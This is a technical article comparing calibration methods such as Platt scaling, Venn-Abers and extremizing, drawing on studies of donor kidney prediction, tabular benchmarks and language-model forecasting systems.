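A modified Brier score may not be proper. In *Predicting Donor Kidney Discard Using Machine Learning*, Schliephacke, Schult and colleagues (2026) used data on 4,080 deceased donors in Germany to predict whether at least one of a donor's kidneys would be transplanted. They fitted Platt scaling on 490 donors and tested it on 817 others, of whom 76.6% had at least one kidney transplanted. They evaluated the predicted probabilities with a balanced Brier score, which averages the squared errors separately for each outcome and then takes the mean of the two averages. This score got worse after Platt scaling for all six models, rising by between 0.005 and 0.032.

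The ordinary Brier score fell from 0.174 to 0.163 for a decision tree, from 0.133 to 0.122 for a random forest and from 0.129 to 0.124 for a boosted model. It changed by at most 0.001 for the other three models. By the formula above, 817 donors are enough to detect an improvement of roughly 0.002 or 0.003, so the three falls are probably real and the other changes could easily be due to chance.

The scores disagree because balancing changes which forecast is best. If a donor's true probability is p and the base rate is ō, the expected balanced score is lowest at the forecast q for which

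q/(1 − q) = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − ō)/ō].

The best forecast under the balanced Brier score is the probability the donor would have if both outcomes were equally common. With a base rate of 76.6%, that is 73% for a donor whose true probability is 90%, and 50% for a donor whose true probability is 76.6%. The balanced score therefore favors models that understate the chance of transplantation. Before correction, the boosted model understated it about as much as a forecast of 70% when the true probability is 80%. Platt scaling removed most of this error, and the boosted model's balanced score rose (worsened) the most.

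Schliephacke and colleagues explain that the balanced score favours probabilities shifted towards 50%, and they judged calibration by other measures. The shift is towards 50% only on average, since the best forecast under this score for a donor with a true probability of 50% would be 23%.

Their results also support keeping "no correction" as an option. The logistic regression was the only model well calibrated before correction, and after Platt scaling it slightly overestimated the chance of transplantation. They recommend calibrating selectively, depending on the type of model.

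### Low calibration error with a high Brier score

Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, appear to have found a case in which Platt scaling destroys information. They asked language models to rate texts from 0 to 100 for qualities such as politeness, and measured each model's confidence that its rating was within a set distance of a human rating. Platt scaling cut the ECE, often from above 0.4 to about 0.03. Wang and colleagues argue that it did so by pushing all the confidences towards the base rate, which they call "resolution collapse". They describe the resulting Brier scores as disproportionately high and prefer temperature scaling because it preserves the ranking of the confidences.

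Platt scaling with a positive slope also preserves the ranking, so it leaves the refinement error unchanged. Resolution depends on the observed frequencies, which don't change when the stated probabilities are moved closer together. Suppose a model is 95% confident in half of its ratings and 85% confident in the rest, but only 28% of the first group and 22% of the second are right.

| Correction | Confidences | ECE | Brier score |
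|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95%, 85% | 0.65 | 0.610 |
| Platt scaling | 28%, 22% | 0 | 0.187 |
| Temperature scaling | 50%, 50% | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| Base rate | 25%, 25% | 0 | 0.188 |

After Platt scaling, the confidences are close together because the model's original confidences barely distinguished its good ratings from its bad ones. The remaining Brier score of 0.187 is all refinement error, which no calibrator can reduce. A reliability diagram with ten bins would make Platt scaling appear to lose information, because 22% and 28% fall in the same bin while 85% and 95% do not. Temperature scaling can't move a confidence from above 50% to below it, so at best it can bring all the confidences close to 50% by raising the temperature.

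The study's results fit this explanation. It reports Brier scores for 16 combinations of a language model and a way of measuring confidence, averaged over nine data sets. In all 16, Platt scaling reduced the Brier score and gave a lower score than temperature scaling. For example, the Brier score for DeepSeek-R1-7B's stated confidence was 0.376 originally, 0.157 after Platt scaling and 0.250 after temperature scaling. In 15 of the 16 combinations, the score after temperature scaling was between 0.247 and 0.258, close to the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always predicting 50%.

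One data set, on how emotionally arousing a text is, shows the pattern. DeepSeek-R1-7B's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.089 after Platt scaling. After temperature scaling, it had a Brier score of 0.248 and an ECE of 0.398. If 10% of the ratings were right, a constant confidence of 10% would give a Brier score of 0.09, and a constant 50% would give 0.25 with an ECE of 0.40. Temperature scaling therefore collapsed the model's confidence towards 50%.

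When ECE is low but the Brier score is high, a more informative measure of confidence is needed, because recalibrating the same scores can't help much. Wang and colleagues tried to provide one by training a small classifier on GPT-5-nano's ratings and stated confidences. Its average Brier score was 0.248 and its ECE was 0.228, both worse than the 0.161 and 0.023 from Platt scaling of GPT-5-nano's stated confidence. The comparison is rough because the classifier makes its own ratings and is right about different texts than GPT-5-nano.

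## Tests of Platt scaling against Venn-Abers

Before Venn-Abers calibration existed, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) compared Platt scaling with isotonic regression on real data, using calibration sets of increasing size. Platt scaling had the lower squared error when the sets were small, and isotonic regression did as well or better from about 1,000 cases. Venn-Abers calibration is a more cautious form of isotonic regression, and later tests show how much that caution helps.

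### Census records

Vovk and colleagues used the Adult data set, a collection of US census records in which the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In their test with the least data, they trained six models on 4,000 records, fitted the calibrators on another 1,000 and scored them on the remaining 43,842. These are the Brier scores, converted to the binary scale:

| Model | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Venn-Abers, single split | Venn-Abers, cross version |
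|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.112 | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| Bagged decision trees | 0.106 | 0.104 | 0.103 | 0.100 |
| Logistic regression | 0.112 | 0.110 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.117 | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| Neural network | 0.113 | 0.114 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
| Support vector machine | 0.114 | 0.111 | 0.110 | 0.109 |

Venn-Abers calibration beat Platt scaling for all six models. With a single split, its score was lower by 0.002 to 0.004 for five of them and by 0.009 for naive Bayes. On the original scale, which is four times as large, naive Bayes scored 0.431 with Venn-Abers and 0.467 with Platt scaling. Isotonic regression also beat Platt scaling for every model except the neural network, which fits the 2005 finding about sets of 1,000 cases.

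The test somewhat favored Venn-Abers because Platt scaling took raw probabilities as its input for every model except the support vector machine. This matters most for naive Bayes, whose probabilities are often so close to 0 or 1 that a sigmoid on the raw values barely separates 99% from 99.99%, although their log-odds are 4.6 and 9.2. The support vector machine is a fairer test because Platt designed his method for the scores it produces, and Venn-Abers still led there by 0.004.

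The cross version also had the advantage of using all 5,000 records for both training and calibration, in rotation, while Platt scaling had a single split. For the neural network, moving from the single split to the cross version lowered the Venn-Abers score by 0.005, more than twice the single-split version's lead over Platt scaling. Platt had suggested cross-validation for fitting the sigmoid, so a fair comparison would use it for both methods.

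With so many test records, chance has little effect on the scores, but every figure in the table depends on the same 5,000 records for training and calibration. Vovk and colleagues found similar patterns on four other data sets, where the cross version usually had the lowest loss. On a fifth data set, of German credit records, all the methods did poorly and their order was mixed.

### Twenty-one models on 30 tasks

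Two much larger benchmarks appeared in 2026. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug tested 21 models on the 30 binary tasks in TabArena, a curated collection of tabular data sets. The models ranged from naive Bayes to TabICL, a neural network pretrained on many other tables. Manokhin and Grønhaug split each task's data into five parts and tested on each in turn. They trained the uncorrected model on all of the other four parts, but held back some of those cases as a calibration set for the corrected versions.

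| Calibrator | Average change in log loss | Runs with lower log loss | Average change in Brier score | Runs with lower Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venn-Abers | −14.2% | 63.2% | −4.14% | 54.2% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67.1% | −3.91% | 57.5% |
| Isotonic regression | slight rise | not given | −3.74% | 52.5% |
| Platt scaling | −9.8% | 49.8% | smaller fall | under 52.5% |

Manokhin and Grønhaug give no exact Brier figures for Platt scaling, but they rank isotonic regression third on both counts, so Platt scaling ranks lower. Venn-Abers calibration had the largest average gain and fewer very bad results than the other methods, but it did not improve the Brier score in almost half of the runs.

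Correction often made the strongest models worse. TabICL, CatBoost (a method that builds many decision trees in sequence) and the Explainable Boosting Machine all tended to rank higher on log loss without correction than with any calibrator. Correction generally helped linear discriminant analysis, a much older and simpler method, and generally hurt CatBoost. But a model's strength alone doesn't determine whether correction helps, since TabPFN, another strong pre-trained network, ranked higher with beta calibration than without it.

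Manokhin and Grønhaug ran every model at its default settings and did no significance tests. They also don't report how many cases they held back for calibration, so their results can't show how the ranking depends on that number.

### Nearly 2,000 experiments

For CalArena, Berta and colleagues collected predictions that other researchers had stored. Each experiment covers one model on one data set, with validation predictions to fit the calibrators and test predictions to score them. The model is therefore the same before and after correction.

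The binary experiments fall into three collections. The first covers eight established models, such as random forests and CatBoost, on 104 tabular datasets. The second covers 11 recent models, including TabICL, on 30 tabular datasets from TabArena. The smallest has 13 experiments with image networks, on breast ultrasound scans, chest images for pneumonia, and photographs of animals and machines. The table gives the average post-hoc improvement, which is the fall in Brier score after correction.

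| Collection | Experiments | Platt, log-odds | Platt, raw probabilities | Venn-Abers | Isotonic | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established models, tables | 832 | 0.0030 | 0.0016 | 0.0028 | 0.0023 | 0.0034 |
| Recent models, tables | 314 | 0.0025 | 0.0005 | 0.0016 | 0.0015 | 0.0025 |
| Image networks | 13 | 0.0339 | 0.0108 | 0.0348 | 0.0302 | 0.0317 |

The benchmark's main ranking uses a different summary, the win rate. This is the share of the other 19 options, including "no correction", that a method beats in an experiment, averaged over the experiments. Across the three collections, the top three methods were quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on log-odds and beta calibration. The team that ran the benchmark also proposed quadratic scaling, which adds a squared term to Platt's straight line.

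On the established models, no method won much more than 60% of its contests, and the uncorrected model won about half. Venn-Abers calibration won barely more often than no correction on both collections of tables. Platt scaling on raw probabilities won less often than no correction on the established models, even though its average improvement there was positive. This can happen when a method makes many forecasts slightly worse and a few much better.

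The results for images were different. The uncorrected networks won less than 20% of their contests, while Platt scaling on log-odds came first with more than 80% and Venn-Abers came fourth. Venn-Abers had the largest average improvement, 0.0009 more than Platt scaling, but that lead means little with only 13 experiments on three data sets. The size of the improvement is much better established, since the 95% interval for each of the two methods lies well above zero.

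On tabular data, the intervals extend about 0.004 or 0.005 either side of the average, so they include zero for every method. Their width mostly reflects how much data sets differ from one another, so they are a poor guide to the gap between two calibrators tested on the same data sets.

The method of choosing each model's settings may also affect how much miscalibration was left to correct. For the established models, Berta and colleagues chose the settings with the lowest log loss on the validation cases, which they then also used to fit the calibrators. This favors settings that already give good probabilities, at least on those cases. For the recent models, they chose settings by AUC, which ignores calibration. The uncorrected model's win rate was lower for the recent models, as one would expect if their settings had left more miscalibration to remove.

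Berta and colleagues attribute much of the difference between calibrators to smoothness. Centered isotonic regression, a variant of isotonic regression that joins the middles of the steps with straight lines, raised the average improvement on tables from 0.0023 to 0.0030 and from 0.0015 to 0.0021. Venn-Abers calibration also has flat stretches, which may partly explain why it did worse than Platt scaling applied to log-odds. But on images, joining the steps lowered the average improvement from 0.0302 to 0.0260.

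Venn-Abers calibration performed less well on tables with three or more classes, where it corrects one class at a time. In 84 experiments with recent models, it worsened the Brier score by 0.0030. Vector scaling, a relative of Platt scaling that gives each class its own slope and intercept, left the score almost unchanged. In 20 experiments with images, both methods improved the score, Venn-Abers by 0.041 and vector scaling by 0.048.

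### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Manokhin and Grønhaug's results favor Venn-Abers calibration over Platt scaling, while Berta and colleagues' results favor Platt scaling on log-odds, at least for tabular data. Differences in the data sets can't explain much of this disagreement, because both benchmarks use 30 binary tasks from TabArena.

Most of the disagreement about Platt scaling probably comes from the input it is given. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* describes that input only as the model's "uncalibrated score", which for most of the 21 models would naturally be a probability. If Manokhin and Grønhaug did use raw probabilities, their results should be compared with CalArena's raw-probability column, and the two benchmarks nearly agree. Manokhin and Grønhaug's order by average Brier score was Venn-Abers, beta, isotonic, Platt. CalArena's averages put these four methods in the same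 order on images. On both collections of tables, the only difference is that beta calibration moves ahead of Venn-Abers.

Conclusions about Venn-Abers differ mainly because one benchmark emphasizes average change and the other emphasizes win rates. The average score can improve even when most runs get worse. Suppose a calibrator halves the Brier score in one run out of ten and raises it by 1% in the other nine. The average change is −4.1%, close to the figure for Venn-Abers. Manokhin and Grønhaug's count of improved runs, 54.2%, is consistent with CalArena's finding that Venn-Abers is only slightly more likely to help than to harm on tabular data. On CalArena's established models, the average improvement from Venn-Abers was only 0.0002 smaller than that from Platt scaling on log-odds.

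Manokhin and Grønhaug's win rate is how often a method beat the uncorrected model, while CalArena's is how often it beat other methods. A calibrator that always improved the model slightly could still have a low win rate in CalArena if most of the others improved it more.

Weak models widen the gap between the averages. Three of Manokhin and Grønhaug's models (naive Bayes, nearest neighbors and a simple neural network) tended to have worse log loss than always predicting the base rate. Almost any calibrator will greatly improve such a model. Some of the models may have been weaker than they would be in practice, because the researchers gave all of them the same minimally processed tables. Nearest neighbors and simple neural networks usually need their inputs on a common scale, or a column of incomes in dollars will outweigh a column of ages in years. Berta and colleagues, by contrast, used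 tuned models, and for the recent collection they accepted only those near the top of a public leaderboard. When a model needs less correction, the calibrator's own estimation errors matter more.

The benchmarks also differ in where their calibration data come from. Manokhin and Grønhaug retrained each model on fewer cases before correcting it, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the calibrator from that of the smaller training set. Either could explain CatBoost's losses. CalArena calibrates on validation predictions that already exist, so it takes no cases from the training set. That is realistic for an analyst who has already set cases aside to tune the model, but one who would have to take them out of the training set is closer to Manokhin and Grønhaug's situation.

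This drawback applies to every calibrator, so it can't explain why Venn-Abers beat Platt scaling in one benchmark and not in the other, but it does matter when deciding whether to correct a strong model at all. When the model was held fixed, Platt scaling on log-odds improved the recent models by an average of 0.0025, so the losses Manokhin and Grønhaug saw among strong models don't show that calibration itself harms them.

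### Random forests and small calibration sets

Neither benchmark reports results by the size of the calibration set. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Random Forest Calibration*, provide better evidence on the effect of size because their 30 data sets range from 130 to 14,980 cases. They divided each data set into ten parts and used one for testing and one for calibration, so the calibration sets held between 13 and about 1,500 cases. They repeated the whole procedure five times.

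Their results for individual data sets show how Platt scaling's lead over Venn-Abers shrinks as the calibration set grows:

| Data sets | Calibration cases | Platt scaling had the lower Brier score | Platt scaling's average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 smallest | 13 to 57 | 15 of 15 | 0.009 |
| 10 middle-sized | 77 to 315 | 7 of 10 | 0.002 |
| 5 largest | 460 to 1,498 | 4 of 5 | 0.0005 |

Platt scaling won even though it took the forest's raw probabilities as its input. With only a few dozen cases, Venn-Abers keeps its probabilities away from 0 and 1, which worsens the Brier score when the forest can already predict most outcomes with confidence. On a data set of banknotes, for example, the tuned forest classified 99% of cases correctly. Its Brier score was 0.006 both before correction and after Platt scaling, but 0.013 after Venn-Abers.

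The groups differ in more than size, and two of the smallest data sets appear to be the same one under different names, since their results are identical. A simulation in the same study avoids both problems. Shaker and Hüllermeier generated cases with known true probabilities, so they could measure the distance from them directly. They kept the training set fixed and varied the calibration set from 2% to 100% of its size. Platt scaling needed less data than Venn-Abers to reach a low and stable error, and Venn-Abers needed less than isotonic regression.

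Their main conclusion is that careful tuning of a forest works as well as correcting it. They searched over settings such as the maximum depth of the trees, and the tuned forest had an average Brier score of 0.088, compared with 0.090 after Platt scaling and 0.095 after Venn-Abers. It beat Platt scaling on 26 of the 30 data sets and Venn-Abers on 28. Using five times as many trees also worked, giving an average of 0.085.

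Deep trees overfit and give extreme probabilities, while shallow ones group very different cases together, so choosing the depth well prevents some of the miscalibration that a calibrator would otherwise have to correct. It can also reduce the grouping loss, which no calibrator can do.

However, tuning can make the score worse. On the largest data set, which consists of brain recordings, the tuned forest scored 0.200 and the default forest 0.068. Platt scaling and Venn-Abers lowered the score only to about 0.178, because they were evidently correcting the tuned forest and could not restore information it had lost.

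The winner differed on other measures. Platt scaling had the lowest average log loss of all the options, at 0.292, compared with 0.302 for the tuned forest and 0.309 for Venn-Abers. Venn-Abers had the best average rank on ECE. Shaker and Hüllermeier warn against giving that result much weight, because ECE favors forecasts concentrated in a few bins, and in their simulation the Venn-Abers forecasts were much less spread out than Platt scaling's.

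### What the tests support

With fewer than about 100 calibration cases, Platt scaling is a better choice than Venn-Abers because its two-parameter curve needs less data than a step function. The direct evidence comes from random forests, but the reason applies to other models too. Leaving a well-tuned model uncorrected may be better still with so few cases. Cross-validation is another option.

Between roughly 100 and 1,000 cases, Platt scaling keeps a small advantage over Venn-Abers on forests. From about 1,000 cases, the choice depends more on the model and on the input to the sigmoid. Venn-Abers did better than Platt scaling on raw probabilities in the Adult results at that size and in CalArena's averages for all three collections. Analysts whose software applies Platt scaling only to raw probabilities therefore have good reason to prefer Venn-Abers once they have enough cases. Platt scaling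 on log-odds is at least as good as Venn-Abers on tabular data and about equal to it on images.

On tabular data, either method should lower the Brier score of a strong, tuned model by only about 0.002 or 0.003. That is often too little to justify removing cases from the training set, but it may be worth having if a validation set already exists. Image networks gain about ten times as much, and naive Bayes and other models with badly distorted probabilities can also gain a lot, so for these models whether to correct matters more than which method to use. Support vector machines are a partial exception to the preference for Platt scaling, because their scores have no log-odds version and Venn-Abers did better on the Adult data, though that result comes from one model on one data set.

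Beta calibration did well in both 2026 benchmarks. Manokhin and Grønhaug found that it improved the Brier score more often than any other method they tried, and it finished in CalArena's top three. However, its third parameter is a disadvantage when data are scarce. On Shaker and Hüllermeier's forests, its average Brier score was 0.093, between those of Platt scaling and Venn-Abers.

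## Recalibrating forecasts of world events

Someone who forecasts elections, wars and interest rates may wait months for a few dozen outcomes, while a hospital can collect a thousand in a month. So these forecasters often choose a correction in advance instead of fitting one. The usual choice is to extremize, or push every probability away from 50%.

### Why forecasts can be too timid

Averaging forecasts is one cause of underconfidence. Suppose an event starts out at 50%, and two analysts each find a piece of evidence that raises it to 70%. If the evidence is independent, someone who had both pieces would multiply the odds (7/3 × 7/3 ≈ 5.4) and forecast 84%, but the average of the two forecasts is 70%. If both analysts relied on the same newspaper article, 70% is right.

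Averaging probabilities also weakens confident forecasts when the forecasters make errors. Suppose the true probability is 90%, one forecaster's log-odds are 1.5 too high and another's are 1.5 too low. They say 98% and 67%, which average 82%. Averaging their log-odds gives 90%.

A single forecaster can also be too cautious. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found that the language models in a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater gave forecasts too close to 50%. They suspect that training on people's ratings of answers causes this. In one example, a model had to estimate the chance that a swimming world record would still stand a month later. It calculated a chance above 99% that the record would survive any given week, but lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknown risks. Another example is less convincing. A model gave a 60% chance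 that an index of corporate bonds would rise, having put the historical frequency at 61%. The index rose, but one rise doesn't show that 60% was too low.

### Extremizing is Platt scaling with a chosen slope

To extremize a forecast q, multiply its log-odds by a number a greater than 1:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a ln(q / (1 − q)).

This is Platt scaling on log-odds with no intercept, and also temperature scaling with a temperature of 1/a. Alur and colleagues prove the equivalence by rewriting an older extremizing formula, p = qᵃ / (qᵃ + (1 − q)ᵃ).

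A common choice for *a* is √3, about 1.73. A forecast of 70% has log-odds of 0.847. Multiplying by √3 gives 1.468, or a probability of 81%. A forecast of 30% becomes 19%, and 50% stays at 50%.

The correction lowers the expected Brier score only if the true probability is closer to the new forecast than to the old one. When it raises a forecast from 70% to 81%, the true probability must be above the midpoint, about 76%.

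| Original forecast | After a slope of 1.73 | Helps if the event happens more often than |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 63% |
| 70% | 81% | 76% |
| 80% | 92% | 86% |
| 90% | 98% | 94% |

Without an intercept, the correction doesn't depend on the question's wording. If a bill has a 70% chance of passing, it has a 30% chance of failing, and the corrected forecasts of 81% and 19% still add up to 100%. With an intercept of −0.5, they would be 72% and 12%, which add up to 84%. An intercept makes sense only when the wording carries information, for example when most questions in a collection resolve as "no".

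### Where the slope of 1.73 comes from

The number comes from a theorem about a different problem. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, studied how to combine experts' estimates of a quantity such as economic growth. Their method averages the estimates and then moves the average away from the prior, the value someone would expect without any expert's information:

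combined estimate = prior + d × (average − prior).

In one example, growth has historically averaged 3%, and three models predict 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. The average prediction is 1.3%. For three experts the recommended d is 1.42, which gives a combined estimate of 0.6%.

Neyman and Roughgarden chose d to give the best worst-case result. They assumed a form of diminishing returns, in which an expert's information is worth less when more is already known. They scored each method by how much it improves on the prior, as a share of the improvement possible with all the experts' information. With five experts, plain averaging guarantees 34% of that possible improvement and extremizing guarantees 41%.

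According to the formula in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the best d is 1.29 for two experts and 1.62 for ten, and it approaches √3 as the number of experts grows. For one expert it is exactly 1, so the theorem gives no reason to extremize a single forecast.

Neyman and Roughgarden also proved that no fixed factor works well in every case. The average needs no correction if all the experts have the same information, but the right factor is the number of experts if each has an independent piece of a total. With ten experts, no single factor can guarantee more than 33% of the possible improvement in both cases.

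The forum post applied the method to log-odds and tested it on 899 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Averaging people's log-odds, with more weight on recent forecasts, gave a Brier score of 0.116. Extremizing away from 50% lowered it to 0.111, and extremizing away from 36%, the share of questions that resolved as "yes", lowered it to 0.106. Nobody knew that share in advance, so the last score is somewhat optimistic. Extremizing away from a prior other than 50% is Platt scaling with an intercept. With a prior of 36% and a slope of 1.73, the intercept is 0.42, and a forecast of 50% becomes 60%.

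### The gain in the AIA Forecaster

The AIA Forecaster runs ten agents, each of which searches the news and gives a probability. A supervisor agent searches further to settle their disagreements, and the system then applies Platt scaling with a slope of √3 to the resulting probability. Alur and colleagues fixed the slope in advance to avoid overfitting to their test questions.

The corrections were compared on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions taken from prediction markets and public data series. Without correction, the average of ten forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140.

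| Correction | Parameters fixed in advance | Fitted on the other ForecastBench questions | Fitted on a different benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Straight line (least squares) | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

The fixed slope lowered the score by 0.0064, or about 6%, to 0.1076. The supervisor may account for some of this reduction, because 0.1076 is also the reported score of the complete system, and the supervisor's forecasts scored 0.1125 before correction. In that case, the slope itself contributed 0.0049.

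Fitting the correction on the same benchmark worked only slightly better than using a fixed slope, and fitting it on a different benchmark worked worse. The best slope in hindsight was 2.27, so the fixed slope was, if anything, too small for these forecasts. The benchmark also took the median forecast of about eight superforecasters, people chosen for their strong forecasting records, on each question. The best slope for those medians was 1.72, so the combined human forecasts were also too close to 50%.

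### Three studies from 2026

The same slope made a newer model's forecasts worse. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied it to forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search. The Brier score rose from 0.1517 to 0.1542 on 243 questions from prediction markets and 1,344 from data series, with the two groups weighted equally.

These forecasts came from single runs, for which Neyman and Roughgarden's formula implies no extremizing. Random errors make some single forecasts too extreme, and a slope above 1 enlarges those errors. Averaging ten runs lowered the score to 0.1417. Multiplying all the single-run probabilities by a constant below 1 lowered the single-run score slightly, to 0.1498, which suggests that the probabilities were too high on average, an error that a slope with no intercept can't correct.

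The rise of 0.0025 could still be due to chance. If the slope moved forecasts by about 8 percentage points, the standard error of the difference would also be about 0.0025, even if all the questions were independent. For the AIA Forecaster's 498 questions, the standard error would be about 0.003, so the evidence for that forecaster's gain is stronger but not conclusive.

Fitted Platt scaling had a much larger effect in a study of scientific hypotheses. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models experimental results from biology and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true, as half of them were. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUCs of 0.737 and 0.752, but their Brier scores were no better than that of a constant 50% forecast. Platt scaling lowered Brier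 scores by 0.077 to 0.102 for models without additional training, but by at most 0.007 for models that the researchers had trained to minimize the Brier score or log loss, because that training had already removed most of the calibration error.

Igoe and colleagues call the untrained models underconfident, by which they mean that the probabilities were too low on average, not too close to 50%. Extremizing would have made this worse, since it turns 25% into 13%. Correcting them required an intercept, which the researchers could fit because they had thousands of hypotheses with known answers.

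ForecastBench takes its questions from nine sources, and a model may be miscalibrated in different ways on each. Kevin Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, therefore tried hierarchical Platt scaling:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a ln(q / (1 − q)) + b + δₛ.

All sources share the slope a and the intercept b, and each source s has its own offset δₛ. The fit minimizes the log loss plus the sum of the squared offsets. This penalty keeps an offset near zero unless the source has enough questions to justify a larger one.

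This produced no clear overall improvement in forecasts by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Preliminary tests with another model, Kimi K2.5, showed small gains on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. When the model saw the market's forecast, ordinary Platt scaling added 0.72 points and the hierarchical version added 0.98. Without the market's forecast, the gains were 1.48 and 1.80. If the Brier score starts at 0.09, a gain of 0.98 points lowers it by about 0.006, of which the offsets account for 0.0015.

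Murphy found the model overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on those from the data service DBnomics. An offset can correct the probabilities for a source if they are all too high or all too low. But if the probabilities are too extreme for one source and too close to 50% for another, each source needs its own slope.

| Forecasts | Correction | Change in Brier score |
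|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues: average of ten runs | Fixed slope | −0.0064 |
| Yuan and colleagues: single runs | Fixed slope | +0.0025 |
| Igoe and colleagues: untrained models | Fitted slope and intercept | −0.077 to −0.102 |
| Igoe and colleagues: trained models | Fitted slope and intercept | At most −0.007 |
| Murphy: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fitted, with source offsets | No clear change |

### Fixed or fitted?

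Applying a fixed slope of 1.73 assumes that the forecasts are too close to 50%. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If 1.73 is the right slope, applying it lowers the expected Brier score by about 0.007. If the forecasts were already calibrated, it raises the score by about the same amount. It lowers the score if the right slope is above roughly 1.3.

A forecaster can use past questions to tell whether the right slope is above or below 1.3, but only if enough of them have resolved. Under the same assumption, a slope fitted on 100 independent questions has a standard error of about a fifth of its value, so if the right slope were 1, the fitted slope would usually fall between 0.6 and 1.4. With 500 questions, the standard error is about a tenth. A forecaster with 30 resolved questions therefore can't learn much from fitting, and should extremize only if they have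 another reason to think their forecasts are too timid, such as having averaged forecasts from people with different information. With several hundred, fitting both a slope and an intercept is safer, because the fit can also show that the forecasts should be moved toward 50% or all shifted up or down.

### Related and changing questions

These sample sizes are for independent questions, but questions about world events often have related outcomes. For example, ForecastBench may ask whether a share price will be higher in 7, 30 and 90 days. Murphy's 400 test cases came from 355 distinct questions and had 791 outcomes. Murphy fitted each correction on all the forecasts except the one being corrected, so other dates of the same question stayed in the fitting data, and he warns that this may make the results optimistic. This especially affects offsets. If most shares rose during the test period,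 the offset for share prices would partly reflect that rise and would be wrong in a period when they fell. A fairer test would keep all versions of a question together, fit the correction on earlier questions and score it on later ones.

Correcting related forecasts separately can also make them inconsistent. If three candidates have forecast chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, a slope of 1.73 changes these to 67%, 19% and 2%, which add up to only 88%. Separate correction can also make existing inconsistencies worse. If a model gives 60% to both an event and its opposite, the same slope raises each forecast to 67%. Yuan and colleagues measured this kind of error as the squared difference between the sum of the two forecasts and 1, and the fixed slope increased it by 61%.

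A language model may also be replaced before most of its questions resolve, and the new model may need a different slope. Analysts can run the new model on questions that have already resolved, but its searches may turn up the answers. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.7% of their search results contained information from after the forecast date. Forecasts based on leaked answers are nearly always right, so they can make the model seem underconfident and lead to a fitted slope that is too steep.

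The guarantee for Venn-Abers calibration also fails when conditions change, because questions from a calm year and a year of war aren't exchangeable. Platt scaling has no such guarantee, but it too works only if the relation between forecasts and outcomes stays roughly the same.

Alur and colleagues tested isotonic regression, on which Venn-Abers calibration is based, but not Venn-Abers calibration itself. When they fitted isotonic regression on a different benchmark, it improved the score by only 0.0006, compared with 0.0036 for Platt scaling. Venn-Abers calibration would avoid isotonic regression's forecasts of 0 and 1, but its less extreme forecasts are a drawback when the original forecasts are already too close to 50%. Suppose the eight highest forecasts in a calibration set all came true, and lower forecasts came true much less often. For a new forecast of 95%, higher than any of the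 eight, the log-loss rule would give 90%, while a slope of 1.73 would give 99%.

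## How errors in probabilities pass into estimates

The last assumption behind choosing a calibrator by its Brier score is that probabilities closer to the truth give better results. When the result is an estimate, whether this holds depends on how its formula uses the probabilities.

### Adding up probabilities

The simplest estimate is a count. To predict how many patients will return, the hospital adds up their probabilities, and dividing by the number of patients gives the predicted share. If q is a patient's stated probability and p the true one, the expected error in the share is

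E(q − p).

These errors keep their signs, so one that is too high can cancel one that is too low, unlike in the Brier score.

The base-rate forecaster's 20% for each of 1,000 patients therefore adds up to the actual 200 readmissions, while the uncorrected model predicts 330. But the model has the better Brier score, so an analyst who chose by Brier score would get the worse count.

The Brier score limits the error in the predicted share, because the average of q − p can't be further from zero than its root mean square. If E(q − p)² is 0.0025, the predicted share is off by at most 5 percentage points. A lower expected score lowers this limit, but the actual error can be anywhere up to it.

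Perfect calibration guarantees the right count on average, but only for the population in which it holds. *SignalCount* (Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates how many records meet a criterion written in plain language, such as patients who stopped a drug because it wasn't working. A fast classifier scores up to 1,000 records, and isotonic regression turns each score into the probability that a slower language model would accept the record. The system then multiplies the average probability by the total number of records. Over 1.66 million pairs of records and criteria, the expected calibration error was 0.0037, but the estimated counts were about 15% too high in total. Probabilities that are too high for one criterion and too low for another can look calibrated when pooled, but each count uses a single criterion. The system widens its 90% intervals to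 allow for this, and they contained the true count in 92% of tests on new customers.

The base-rate forecaster's success also depends on the mix of patients staying the same. Suppose that next month 400 patients come from the hospital's top group, 300 from the middle and 300 from the lowest, and each group returns at its usual rate. The corrected probabilities of 60%, 20% and 4% add up to the correct total of 312, while the base-rate forecaster still predicts 200, so here the closer probabilities give the better estimate. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) notes that averaging calibrated probabilities is accurate when the mix of cases changes but the chance of the outcome for each kind of case doesn't.

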